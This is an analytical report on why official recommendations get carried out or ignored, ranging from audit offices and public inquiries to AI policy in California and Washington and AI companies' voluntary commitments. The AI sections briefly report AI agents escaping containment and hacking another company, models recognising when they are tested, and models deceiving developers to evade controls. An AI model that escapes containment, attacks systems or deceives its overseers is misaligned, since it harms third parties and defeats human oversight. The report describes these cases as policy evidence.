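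Legal deadlines don't guarantee action either. According to 2015 testimony published by the Mercatus Center, the law limits how long agencies can take to accept or reject an inspector general's recommendation, and then to complete any action they have agreed to. They normally have a year from the report to finish. Yet HHS's list of open recommendations in September 2025 included 443 from its inspector general, all of which had been open for a year or more. Some agencies also don't fully comply with the requirement to publish such lists. GAO found in 2023 that 20 of 24 agencies included the required information on their open recommendations, and 16 followed the rules for submitting it.

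Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the best-known statistical work on commissions, covered American national security commissions since the 1980s. Commissions appointed after a disaster or scandal were more likely to bring about reform. The South Korean case fits this pattern, although a government that appoints a commission in a crisis may already have decided to change something.

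### Whether too many recommendations get in the way

Reviewers and recipients often say that long lists of recommendations are counterproductive. The best numbers on this come from *Enhancing the Oversight Impact of Chile’s Supreme Audit Institution*, a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies public policy.

Chile's national audit office checks whether public bodies obey laws and procedures, and lists each breach as an "observation" for the body to correct. It issued 57,613 observations between 2015 and 2020. Of the 46,183 that were followed up, the audited bodies had corrected 23,124, or 50%.

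The 592 bodies that received the most observations accounted for 74.4% of the corrected ones and 79% of the uncorrected ones. Applying those shares to the totals gives:

- the 592 busiest bodies: 17,204 / (17,204 + 17,408) = 50% corrected
- all the others: 5,920 / (5,920 + 4,628) = 56% corrected

So the busiest bodies did about six percentage points worse. Overload can explain only part of this modest gap. The audit office chooses to audit where it sees more risk, which often means badly staffed municipalities that would struggle with a short list too. It also counts uncorrected observations when it decides whom to audit next. A body that ignores observations therefore receives more of them, so a long list can result from inaction as well as cause it.

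The interviews are more persuasive about how overload works. Internal auditors told the OECD that some of their staff spent all their time answering audit observations and had none left to prevent new ones. Deadlines never exceeded 60 working days, even for construction contracts or disciplinary cases that take longer. Auditors were under informal pressure to find as many faults as possible, and managers who ignored the results seldom faced consequences.

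English hospitals describe a similar problem. From March 2023, HSSIB chaired meetings and workshops with NHS organisations, regulators and academics about why so much safety advice isn't acted on. In *Recommendations but no action* (2024), HSSIB reports that hospitals felt "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations, and a national register for maternity and newborn care alone holds 708. Different bodies repeated or contradicted one another because they didn't know what the others were working on.

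HSSIB calls this "noise". Hospitals responded by focusing on immediate dangers and on recommendations addressed directly to them. They also felt unable to reject bad advice, because refusing a recommendation with "safety" in its title looks defensive. Most recommendations came without a cost estimate, so hospitals tended to start with those that matched existing funding. Members of the group thought political favour also helped. Their examples included the review of maternity deaths in Shrewsbury and Telford, and Martha's Rule, which gives patients and families a way to request an urgent second opinion.

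This evidence comes from workshops, and hospitals have an interest in getting fewer demands. HSSIB acknowledged that it doesn't cost its own recommendations either. Macrae (2025), in *Why safety recommendations don’t (always) work*, also puts abundance first among eight problems with safety recommendations, but bases this on an argument about how hospitals work and doesn't measure the effect.

GAO's experience suggests that coordination matters more than the number of recommendations. GAO sends federal agencies more than a thousand recommendations a year, and they complete most of them. These all come from one auditor, which keeps a single list, marks the priorities and can withdraw old items. A hospital, by contrast, has to reconcile demands from dozens of bodies, none of which is responsible for the total.

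Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch issued hundreds of recommendations in the 1980s and 1990s, many of which told the recipient exactly what to do. It told HSSIB that it changed its approach because of the noise this created. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, and leaves the solution to the recipient. It also doesn't repeat a rejected recommendation without new evidence, whereas the NTSB repeats old ones after new accidents. Nobody seems to have compared the branch's results before and after the change.

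### Ireton's advice to public inquiries

Much the same advice appears in a 2025 briefing for the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, drew on inquiry reports, evidence to Parliament and the experience of senior Australian practitioners. Ireton, a law professor in Nottingham, recommends that inquiries:

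- connect each recommendation explicitly to a finding
- test drafts on the people who would have to carry them out
- name a department, agency or office-holder, and a lead body where several must act
- make fewer recommendations, within the recipient's means
- issue some before the final report if the evidence is ready

Several of these would have helped in the earlier cases. A named office-holder, for example, might have ensured that the actions from Exercise Alice were carried out. Yet each piece of advice rests on documents and practitioners' judgement, not on a comparison of implementation rates. One example is the claim that shorter lists do better. Ireton notes that the Mid Staffordshire inquiry made 290 recommendations, the Bichard inquiry into failures before the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham made 31, and an inquiry into children's care in Jersey made 8. The average across British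 inquiries from 1990 to 2024 was about 59, based on the Institute for Government totals in Solicitors Journal. These counts show how much inquiries vary, but they don't show whether governments were more likely to complete the shorter lists.

Consultation is equally popular, and its effect on implementation is equally untested. In EUROSAI's *Follow-up of Implementation of Audit Recommendations* (2020), 27 of 33 European audit offices said they based recommendations on a dialogue with the audited body. Dialogue could raise the implementation rate by making recommendations more practical, or by letting the audited body talk the auditor out of anything difficult.

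Ireton distinguishes oversight from scrutiny. Oversight means requiring organisations to report their progress, so it depends on what they choose to say. Scrutiny means checking that progress independently, for example by visiting. Some inquiries have done both while still open. The inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing asked for written updates about three months after a report, then for signed statements from named individuals, and finally questioned some of them in public. The chair of the Grenfell inquiry declined to hold similar hearings because the law did not expressly allow them. Sir Michael Bichard announced that he would reconvene his inquiry after six months to check on progress. He had no legal basis for doing so, but the government accepted this.

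Ireton favours the Australian system, in which independent monitors oversee implementation after an inquiry closes. A monitor typically serves about four years, visits sites and reports to parliament at least annually. The Victorian bushfires monitor had a team of four and dealt directly with a senior contact in each department, raising delays privately before reporting them. Ireton says that monitors have in some cases got every accepted recommendation implemented.

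The 100% figure needs some caution because it comes from testimony to the House of Lords, partly by Neil Comrie, who was the bushfires monitor himself. It also leaves out recommendations that the government rejected. A government that agrees to appoint a monitor who could embarrass it in front of parliament probably already intended to do more than most. Monitors may still work very well, but we can't yet separate their effect from the willingness of the governments that appoint them.

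Britain has not tried the idea on any scale. The health department has said it will draw on the workshops to design a national mechanism for tracking safety recommendations, according to HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings*.

### Three explanations

The political scientist Thomas Birkland offers the best-known explanation for why disasters matter. In *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he studied "focusing events". These are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Such an event pushes a neglected problem up the political agenda for a while. Change then depends heavily on whether an organised group has a proposal ready. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy, but there was much less of one for hurricanes.

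Train control fits this account closely, because the NTSB had a remedy ready when the Chatsworth collision happened. The account fits HHS's data network badly, since Covid-19 was a very large focusing event and the legal requirement was already in place. Political attention may help most with decisions politicians can make themselves, such as passing a law, and much less with the years of administrative work that follow.

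The sociologist Lee Clarke is more pessimistic. Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examined plans for cleaning up large oil spills, surviving a nuclear war and evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". Organisations had almost no experience of such events and little reason to think the plans would work, but the plans reassured regulators and the public that somebody was in control. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the oil industry could not do what its plan had promised. Birkland later applied the phrase to some after-action reports, arguing that agencies produce them quickly to prove they have done something.

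Matt Hancock was reassured by the structure behind Cygnus, which is a good example of what Clarke meant. But the theory is hard to test, because a plan that officials wrote for show looks the same from outside as one they meant to finish before they lost staff to Brexit. The internal emails about missing resources suggest that at least some of the people working on Cygnus were sincere. One could tell the two kinds of plan apart by giving the team money and time and seeing whether it then provided the beds, staff and training.

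Alastair Stark thinks the usual view of inquiries is too pessimistic. *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018) compared inquiries after crises in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, relying largely on interviews. Stark found that they had led to learning, including better policies and changes in how organisations worked together. Critics tend to overlook these changes because they are technical and happen long after the press has lost interest. With Sophie Yates, Stark later argued for consulting widely when designing a recommendation but making only a few bodies responsible for delivering it.

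Stark and the pessimists disagree less than they seem to. Stark asks whether governments changed anything in response to an inquiry, and they often did. Canada set up a public health agency after SARS, and England got an independent health inspectorate after Bristol. The record is more disappointing if the question is whether the next disaster was prevented. Stark's evidence also has a weakness, because people who spent years on a reform are likely to think it mattered.

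### Why the pattern could be misleading

Reviewers choose what to ask for, and this alone could produce most of the differences in implementation rates. Suppose that addressees follow 90% of easy recommendations and 30% of hard ones, whoever makes them. An auditor whose list is 80% easy and an inquiry whose list is 20% easy would then get:

- auditor: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%
- inquiry: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

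In this example, the auditor's rate equals GAO's latest figure even though follow-up contributed nothing to it. The real numbers are unknown because GAO doesn't publish a difficulty score for each recommendation.

Reviewers of hospital incidents can strongly favour recommendations that are easy to carry out. Peter Hibbert and colleagues (2018) examined 227 investigations of serious incidents in the Australian state of Victoria, which produced 1,137 recommendations. They rated only 8% of the recommendations as strong, meaning likely to remove the hazard, for instance by changing equipment. They rated 48% as weak, such as more training or a revised policy. In 72% of the investigations, there were no strong recommendations at all. A hospital could therefore implement almost all the recommendations it received without becoming much safer.

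Changing practice in response to audits can do harm. In a study of public purchasing in Chile, summarised in the Cato Institute's *Can Audits Backfire*, audits led agencies to use fewer competitive auctions and more direct contracts. Auctions had more rules to break, so auditors made more than twice as many checks on them and found twice as many infractions, which gave officials a good reason to avoid auctions. Among the products that had shifted heavily to direct contracts, prices rose where researchers could compare them.

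Self-reporting also distorts the results, as the NTSB's disputes with the Coast Guard and other agencies showed. A study that relied on agencies' own accounts could find that vaguely worded recommendations seem to be followed more often, just because it is easier to claim to have followed them.

Hindsight, by contrast, makes governments look more negligent than they are. If governments ignore 1,000 warnings and ten of the dangers come true within a decade, inquiries will find an ignored warning behind each of the ten disasters, even though 99% of the ignored warnings were not followed by disaster. Studying only those ten disasters can't show whether heeding warnings helps, because we also need to know what happened after the warnings that governments heeded. If five disasters followed 1,000 heeded warnings, and the dangers were otherwise alike, acting on a warning halved the risk.

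The table of ten cases has the same fault. Few people outside the British government would have heard of Exercise Alice if a coronavirus had not arrived four years later. The table leaves out exercises where officials quietly completed the actions, and exercises where leaving them unfinished never mattered.

### A better study

A study that avoided these problems would start from the day reviewers issue their recommendations, before anyone knows which will turn out to matter. It would take every recommendation from a broad set of reviewers, including those whose subject never produces a disaster. Researchers would then:

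- have independent experts score each recommendation for cost, difficulty, importance and the need for a new law, without telling them who made it or what happened next
- check implementation after two, five and ten years, using documents and visits, with the same standard for every reviewer
- record acceptance, implementation and effect separately
- compare recommendations with similar scores that differ in one feature, such as a named official

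Even careful matching would leave some doubt, because reviewers may know things about a recommendation that the scores don't capture. For features that reviewers control, random assignment is the best way to address this. The OECD proposed a pilot in Chile in which some municipalities would get a meeting to explain the auditors' observations, others the meeting and flexible deadlines, and the rest neither. It rejected a fully randomised trial because there were probably too few audits under way.

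That seems too cautious if the audit office were willing to include more than the municipalities. A standard rule of thumb for the number of audit reports needed in each group is

n = 16 × s² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is how much the share of corrected observations varies between reports, measured as a standard deviation. A share can't have a standard deviation above about 0.5. So detecting a rise of ten percentage points needs at most 16 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 400 reports per group. With around five observations per report, Chile's auditors were following up roughly 1,500 reports a year. Bodies with several reports would have to stay in one group, which would raise the number needed somewhat.

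The proposed pilot also had an easily fixed flaw. It would have measured the benefit of flexible deadlines by comparing municipalities that got both a meeting and flexible deadlines with those that got neither, which can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the meeting. The right comparison is with municipalities that got only the meeting. Researchers would also need to count corrections on a fixed date, since a later deadline makes it easier to be on time.

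Chile has already shown that an audit office can run a randomized experiment. *Audit threats and year-end spending by government agencies* compared 100 randomly chosen agencies with 100 others. Two weeks before the financial year ended, the head of the audit office sent the first 100 a letter warning of audits, and they cut their year-end spending. In Brazil, the federal government chose towns to audit by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used the lottery to estimate that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. Neither study tested recommendations, but an auditor could randomize in the same way whether it names an official, sends reminders or visits in person.

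Researchers cannot randomly assign a disaster, a budget or a parliamentary majority. To study their effects, researchers would still have to compare similar recommendations made before and after a disaster, and find cases where the money or the votes arrived for reasons unrelated to the recommendation.

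## AI recommendations made to governments

Unlike reviews of crashes or epidemics, most official advice on advanced AI was written before any major disaster, and much of it is recent. But enough time has passed to see what happened to the advice of an American national commission and a group of experts in California, and to a presidential order that agencies carried out almost completely before the next president revoked it.

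### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and included draft legislation, so members of Congress could introduce its proposals without having to write the bills.

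The commission also sent Congress proposals before publishing its final report, and some became law in the annual defence authorisation act two months before the report came out. One put the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the deputy defence secretary. Another set up a task force to plan a shared computing resource for AI researchers, an idea Stanford University was also promoting.

The commission stayed open for about six months after its final report. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* says that the commission planned to focus on getting specific proposals into the next defence act. This was a shrewd choice, because Congress has passed a defence act every year for six decades, while most other bills never become law. Schmidt then funded a private successor with some of the same staff.

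The same 2018 law created a similar commission on cybersecurity, but gave four of its seats to sitting members of Congress, who could introduce its recommendations as legislation themselves.

There is no agreed figure for the share of the AI commission's recommendations that were implemented. The commission gave advice at several levels, from broad goals to specific steps for named agencies, so the total depends on which level one counts. It is also unclear whether to include proposals that became law before the final report.

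The larger requests did much worse than the organisational ones. Draft text saves legislators work, but larger requests also need money and votes. The commission wanted the government's non-defence spending on AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Congress did not come close to that, and it did not create the proposed digital service academy, a university to train technologists for government. The chip subsidies of 2022 were an expensive exception. The commission had argued for them, but so had the semiconductor industry, during a global chip shortage.

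### How a veto led to California's expert report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of the state's members of Congress had intervened, which is unusual for a state bill.

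In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis, Newsom objected to rules that were not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do.

The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and finished in June. The report set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. Much of the wording is permissive. Policymakers "may consider" broader protection for whistleblowers, for example. The recommendations from Crimson Contagion, the American flu exercise, had the same weakness.

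But the California group had unusually receptive readers. Newsom had asked for the advice, and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, 104 days after the final report. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill was an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and was much narrower than SB 1047.

Not all of SB 53 can be credited to the report. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, five months before the report was finished, and by spring it already included whistleblower protections. He added most of the transparency and incident-reporting rules in July, so the report is more likely to have influenced those.

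### What SB 53 adopted, weakened and dropped

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the experts' main proposals with the law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The verdicts are rough judgements.

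| Experts' proposal | What SB 53 does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Adopted |
| Disclose security practices | The framework must cover how they protect unreleased models from theft | Adopted |
| Disclose testing before release | Large developers must summarise their tests, but only those for catastrophic risks | Weakened |
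| Disclose how they obtained training data | Nothing, though a 2024 law covers part of this | Dropped |
| Track how people use the models | Nothing | Dropped |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protects employees whose job involves managing the most serious risks | Weakened |
| Collect incident reports from developers and the public | Developers must report and the public may | Adopted |
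| Consider letting an agency widen the reporting criteria | Nothing | Dropped |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Nothing | Dropped |
| Keep the law's thresholds up to date | A state department must review them every year | Adopted |

By this count, the law adopted four of the ten proposals, weakened two and dropped four. Grouping the proposals differently would change the rate, and the experts had offered several only as options. Newsom later said in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that SB 53 "built on" the report, which is true but would also be true of a law that adopted less of it.

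SB 53 left out some of the areas where the experts had found the least transparency. In a 2024 index they cited, major developers scored an average of 15% for transparency about the effects of their models once in use, which the law does not address. The average was 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks, which the law does address.

The most important omission from SB 53 is outside evaluation. The experts named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as the three main instruments for increasing transparency. The opening of SB 53 repeats their sentence almost word for word but leaves out third-party evaluations. A July version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Large developers must now describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved in testing,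 though a company that used none could arguably comply by saying so.

The experts also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing and let companies ban people who do it. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for this protection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

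Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the whistleblower protections in California's AI law, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections do not cover contractors, or engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety incidents.

However, the experts had worried about employees who see a company break its own safety policy. Breaking such a policy was usually legal, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking one now violates state law. An older California law already protects employees in general when they report violations. For ordinary employees, the reports that remain unprotected are mostly about dangers that break no law.

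The duty to follow the framework may matter more than any disclosure rule, although each company writes its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face these penalties.

### Why the law missed the first serious incident

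In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho.

The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model without permission, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
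- A model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

The law will therefore usually not cover a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, unless the model also deceived its developer.

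The experts are partly responsible for this. They advised starting with a narrow definition because broad ones in other fields had buried useful reports among trivial ones. But they meant the definition to grow, and suggested regular reviews and an agency with the power to extend it. Legislators adopted the narrow definition without these provisions. The law's annual review covers only which models and developers count as "frontier", not what counts as an incident, so the legislature has to broaden the definition itself.

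SB 1047 might have done better, because it would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. A model escaping containment could well have qualified, though a report filed after the attack would not have prevented it. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, but Wiener wrote the bill and is not neutral.

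California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its security, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", but no court has ruled on that claim yet.

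It is too early to know how well SB 53 works overall. The first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, and they will contain only anonymised totals. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether a low total means few incidents or poor reporting. The experts had warned that even compulsory reporting systems can miss a lot, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

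### California's second round of recommendations

The summer's incidents revived several ideas from SB 1047. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluation. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying organisations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

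California has only partly implemented the dropped proposal. The governor's account of the new laws describes rules for auditors, and two months later the state was still recommending that companies be required to use auditors. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* nevertheless suggests that audits are now compulsory.

Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, including ways to shut down dangerous models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that this brought back parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November:

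| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audits | Companies describe what they use | Compulsory testing from training to deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Nothing | The same, and the state can order a shutdown |
| Incidents | Report if the risk of critical harm rises | Report mainly after serious harm | Wider reporting |
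| AI that designs its successor | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | State power to limit it |

In the first three rows, the veto and the expert report delayed stronger measures by at least two years. This doesn't prove the veto was a mistake, because in 2024 nobody could point to models that had escaped their test environments. The governor's office could cite dozens in November 2026. But a catastrophe could have happened before that evidence existed, and the experts had warned against waiting for observed harm.

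The new recommendations still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will have to decide whether to support them. Many British inquiry reports lost their sponsors through similar turnover.

California has no official body to follow up on the 2025 report, but some of the people who wrote it have done part of that work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is a guide to applying SB 53. The guide's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report. One contributor now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so the guide has a good chance of being read there. Another, who co-led the 2025 report, has joined the AI company Anthropic. The people who worked on both documents know the subject well, but they are not independent judges of their own advice.

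The advice also spread beyond California, so a count limited to that state would miss laws passed elsewhere. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois had passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting by October 2026.

### The executive order of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that turned some earlier advice into instructions to government agencies. For example, it required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the shared computing resource that the national security commission had recommended.

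Stanford researchers counted about 150 requirements, most due within a year. Each was assigned to an agency, and most had a deadline in days, such as 90, 180 or 270. Few recommendations after pandemic exercises were as clear.

After a year, the White House announced that the agencies had completed more than 100 actions, all on time. The White House was judging its own programme, but GAO, the congressional auditor, also examined 13 management and staffing requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

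Many of the actions were reports, guidance or appointments, which an agency can finish on time without making anyone safer. The order's most forceful measure, which was harder to complete, used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for this in September 2024 but never finalised it.

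President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Trump had promised to do so during the election campaign, so the decision was deliberate, unlike the neglect that ended the Cygnus work. Three days later, he signed a new order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

Several parts survived:

- The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.
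- Agencies kept their chief AI officers under new guidance in April 2025.
- The computing pilot continued.
- California used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53.

An implementation rate calculated in October 2024 would have been accurate and close to 100% for the actions then due, but within three months it would have been a poor guide to which rules still applied. Reviewers normally stop checking a recommendation once they close it as implemented, so later reversals go unrecorded. If a president can cancel a measure with a signature, a follow-up body would need to check it again after each change of government.

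A state law is harder to cancel, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could undo much of it without California's consent.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments agreed to commission it at a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

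The report is designed not to recommend policies. This lets governments that disagree about regulation still agree on the evidence, and nobody can dismiss the science by attacking an accompanying proposal. But it also gives no one anything to implement, so an implementation rate cannot be calculated.

The report may still have influenced how officials think, and there are some traces of this. Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from the first edition, and Bengio reviewed their draft. That edition also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose the wrong policy if they act early and may be too late if they wait. Ziosi uses the same term to explain the purpose of SB 53, which requires companies to produce evidence that can inform later laws.

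A shared phrase is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the same people often work on both kinds of document. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, also helped write the guide to SB 53. A shared phrase doesn't show that a legislator changed a vote, and it may show only that a small group of specialists talk to one another.

A better test would trace the influence of a particular finding. The 2026 edition reported that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes tests before release less reliable. If officials absorbed this, new rules should depend less on a single round of testing. California's recommendations of November 2026 fit this pattern, calling for checks during training, development and deployment. But the summer's incidents supported the same change and had far more publicity. To tell which influenced officials, researchers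 could ask them what they had read and compare drafts of laws from before and after February 2026.

### Government exercises on AI incidents

Governments have also begun to practice responding to AI emergencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and held a second in September.

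In January 2025 CISA published a playbook that drew on both exercises and explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems. This was a concrete and fairly quick result, but CISA does not appear to have published an after-action report, or an action plan with named owners, for either exercise.

Both would therefore fall short of the standard that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry set for British exercises. There may be good security reasons to withhold some details of how an attack could succeed, but those reasons are weaker for a list of unfinished tasks. Unless such a list is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the exercises found a problem that the attack on Hugging Face later exposed. Governments may also have held exercises that they have not announced.

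### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
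| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff placed inside companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
| Direct limits on AI-run AI research | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |
| Sponsors | Democratic, after a bipartisan first version | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

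Every bill now includes outside evaluation, which California dropped from SB 53 in 2025. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, much as SB 813 does. SAFE would have the government do the evaluations and would let CAISI, a Biden-era institute since renamed, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. California had recommended a similar power about two weeks earlier. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to others, similar to the part of SB 1047 that companies most disliked.

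These similarities do not show that Congress followed anyone's advice. The bills came after months of incidents, and legislators facing the same problem may well choose the same remedies. The incidents probably explain the timing, while the earlier reports and state laws had already supplied detailed proposals. Thomas Birkland's account of disasters and policy would predict this combination.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force. But none is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI bills had cleared House committees by September 2026 and none had reached the floor. SAFE is still a discussion draft. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced, although Democrats, who sponsor most of these proposals, will then take control.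 Most of SAFE's measures would begin 18 months after passage.

The White House has moved faster on safety audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the companies comply, the government will have achieved in weeks what California's experts proposed in 2025 and the state's legislature declined to require. But the next president could drop the policy as easily as Trump dropped Biden's. In practice, the administration also already approves advanced models before release. MONITOR would write that practice into law, so ending it would take a vote in Congress.

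## AI companies: promises, outside advice and their own incident reviews

Congress has passed none of the three bills, and California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Until then, what American AI companies did to prevent catastrophes depended mostly on promises they had made to governments. Promises are in one respect simpler to study than recommendations, because the company has already accepted them and researchers need only check whether it carried them out and what effect they had.

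### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (have people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and protect their model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

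Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Many disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments, such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

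The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the count ended.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. One passage in the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the other results. Three companies earned credit on two of the three security questions, and two others earned credit on at least one. If those two earned credit on one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was also low, at 34%.

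The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because companies that make neither could get full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

A company may have scored low only because it published nothing, as with the blank entries in the Thirlwall Inquiry's table. The companies had promised public reports for just one of the eight commitments, and publishing details of their security could help thieves.

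A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, for example, but they would surely have done that anyway to sell them. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company with weaker models could argue that the promise didn't require anything of it.

The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what would count as evidence of completion, and that companies report on their progress after, for instance, six months.

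### Who published a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework had to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding part, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep risks below those thresholds.

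Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had frameworks before 2025. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last days before the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI released only a draft in February and did not finish it until August. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. So:

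- published by December 2025: 12 / 20 = 60%
- published a final version on time: at most 11 / 20 = 55%

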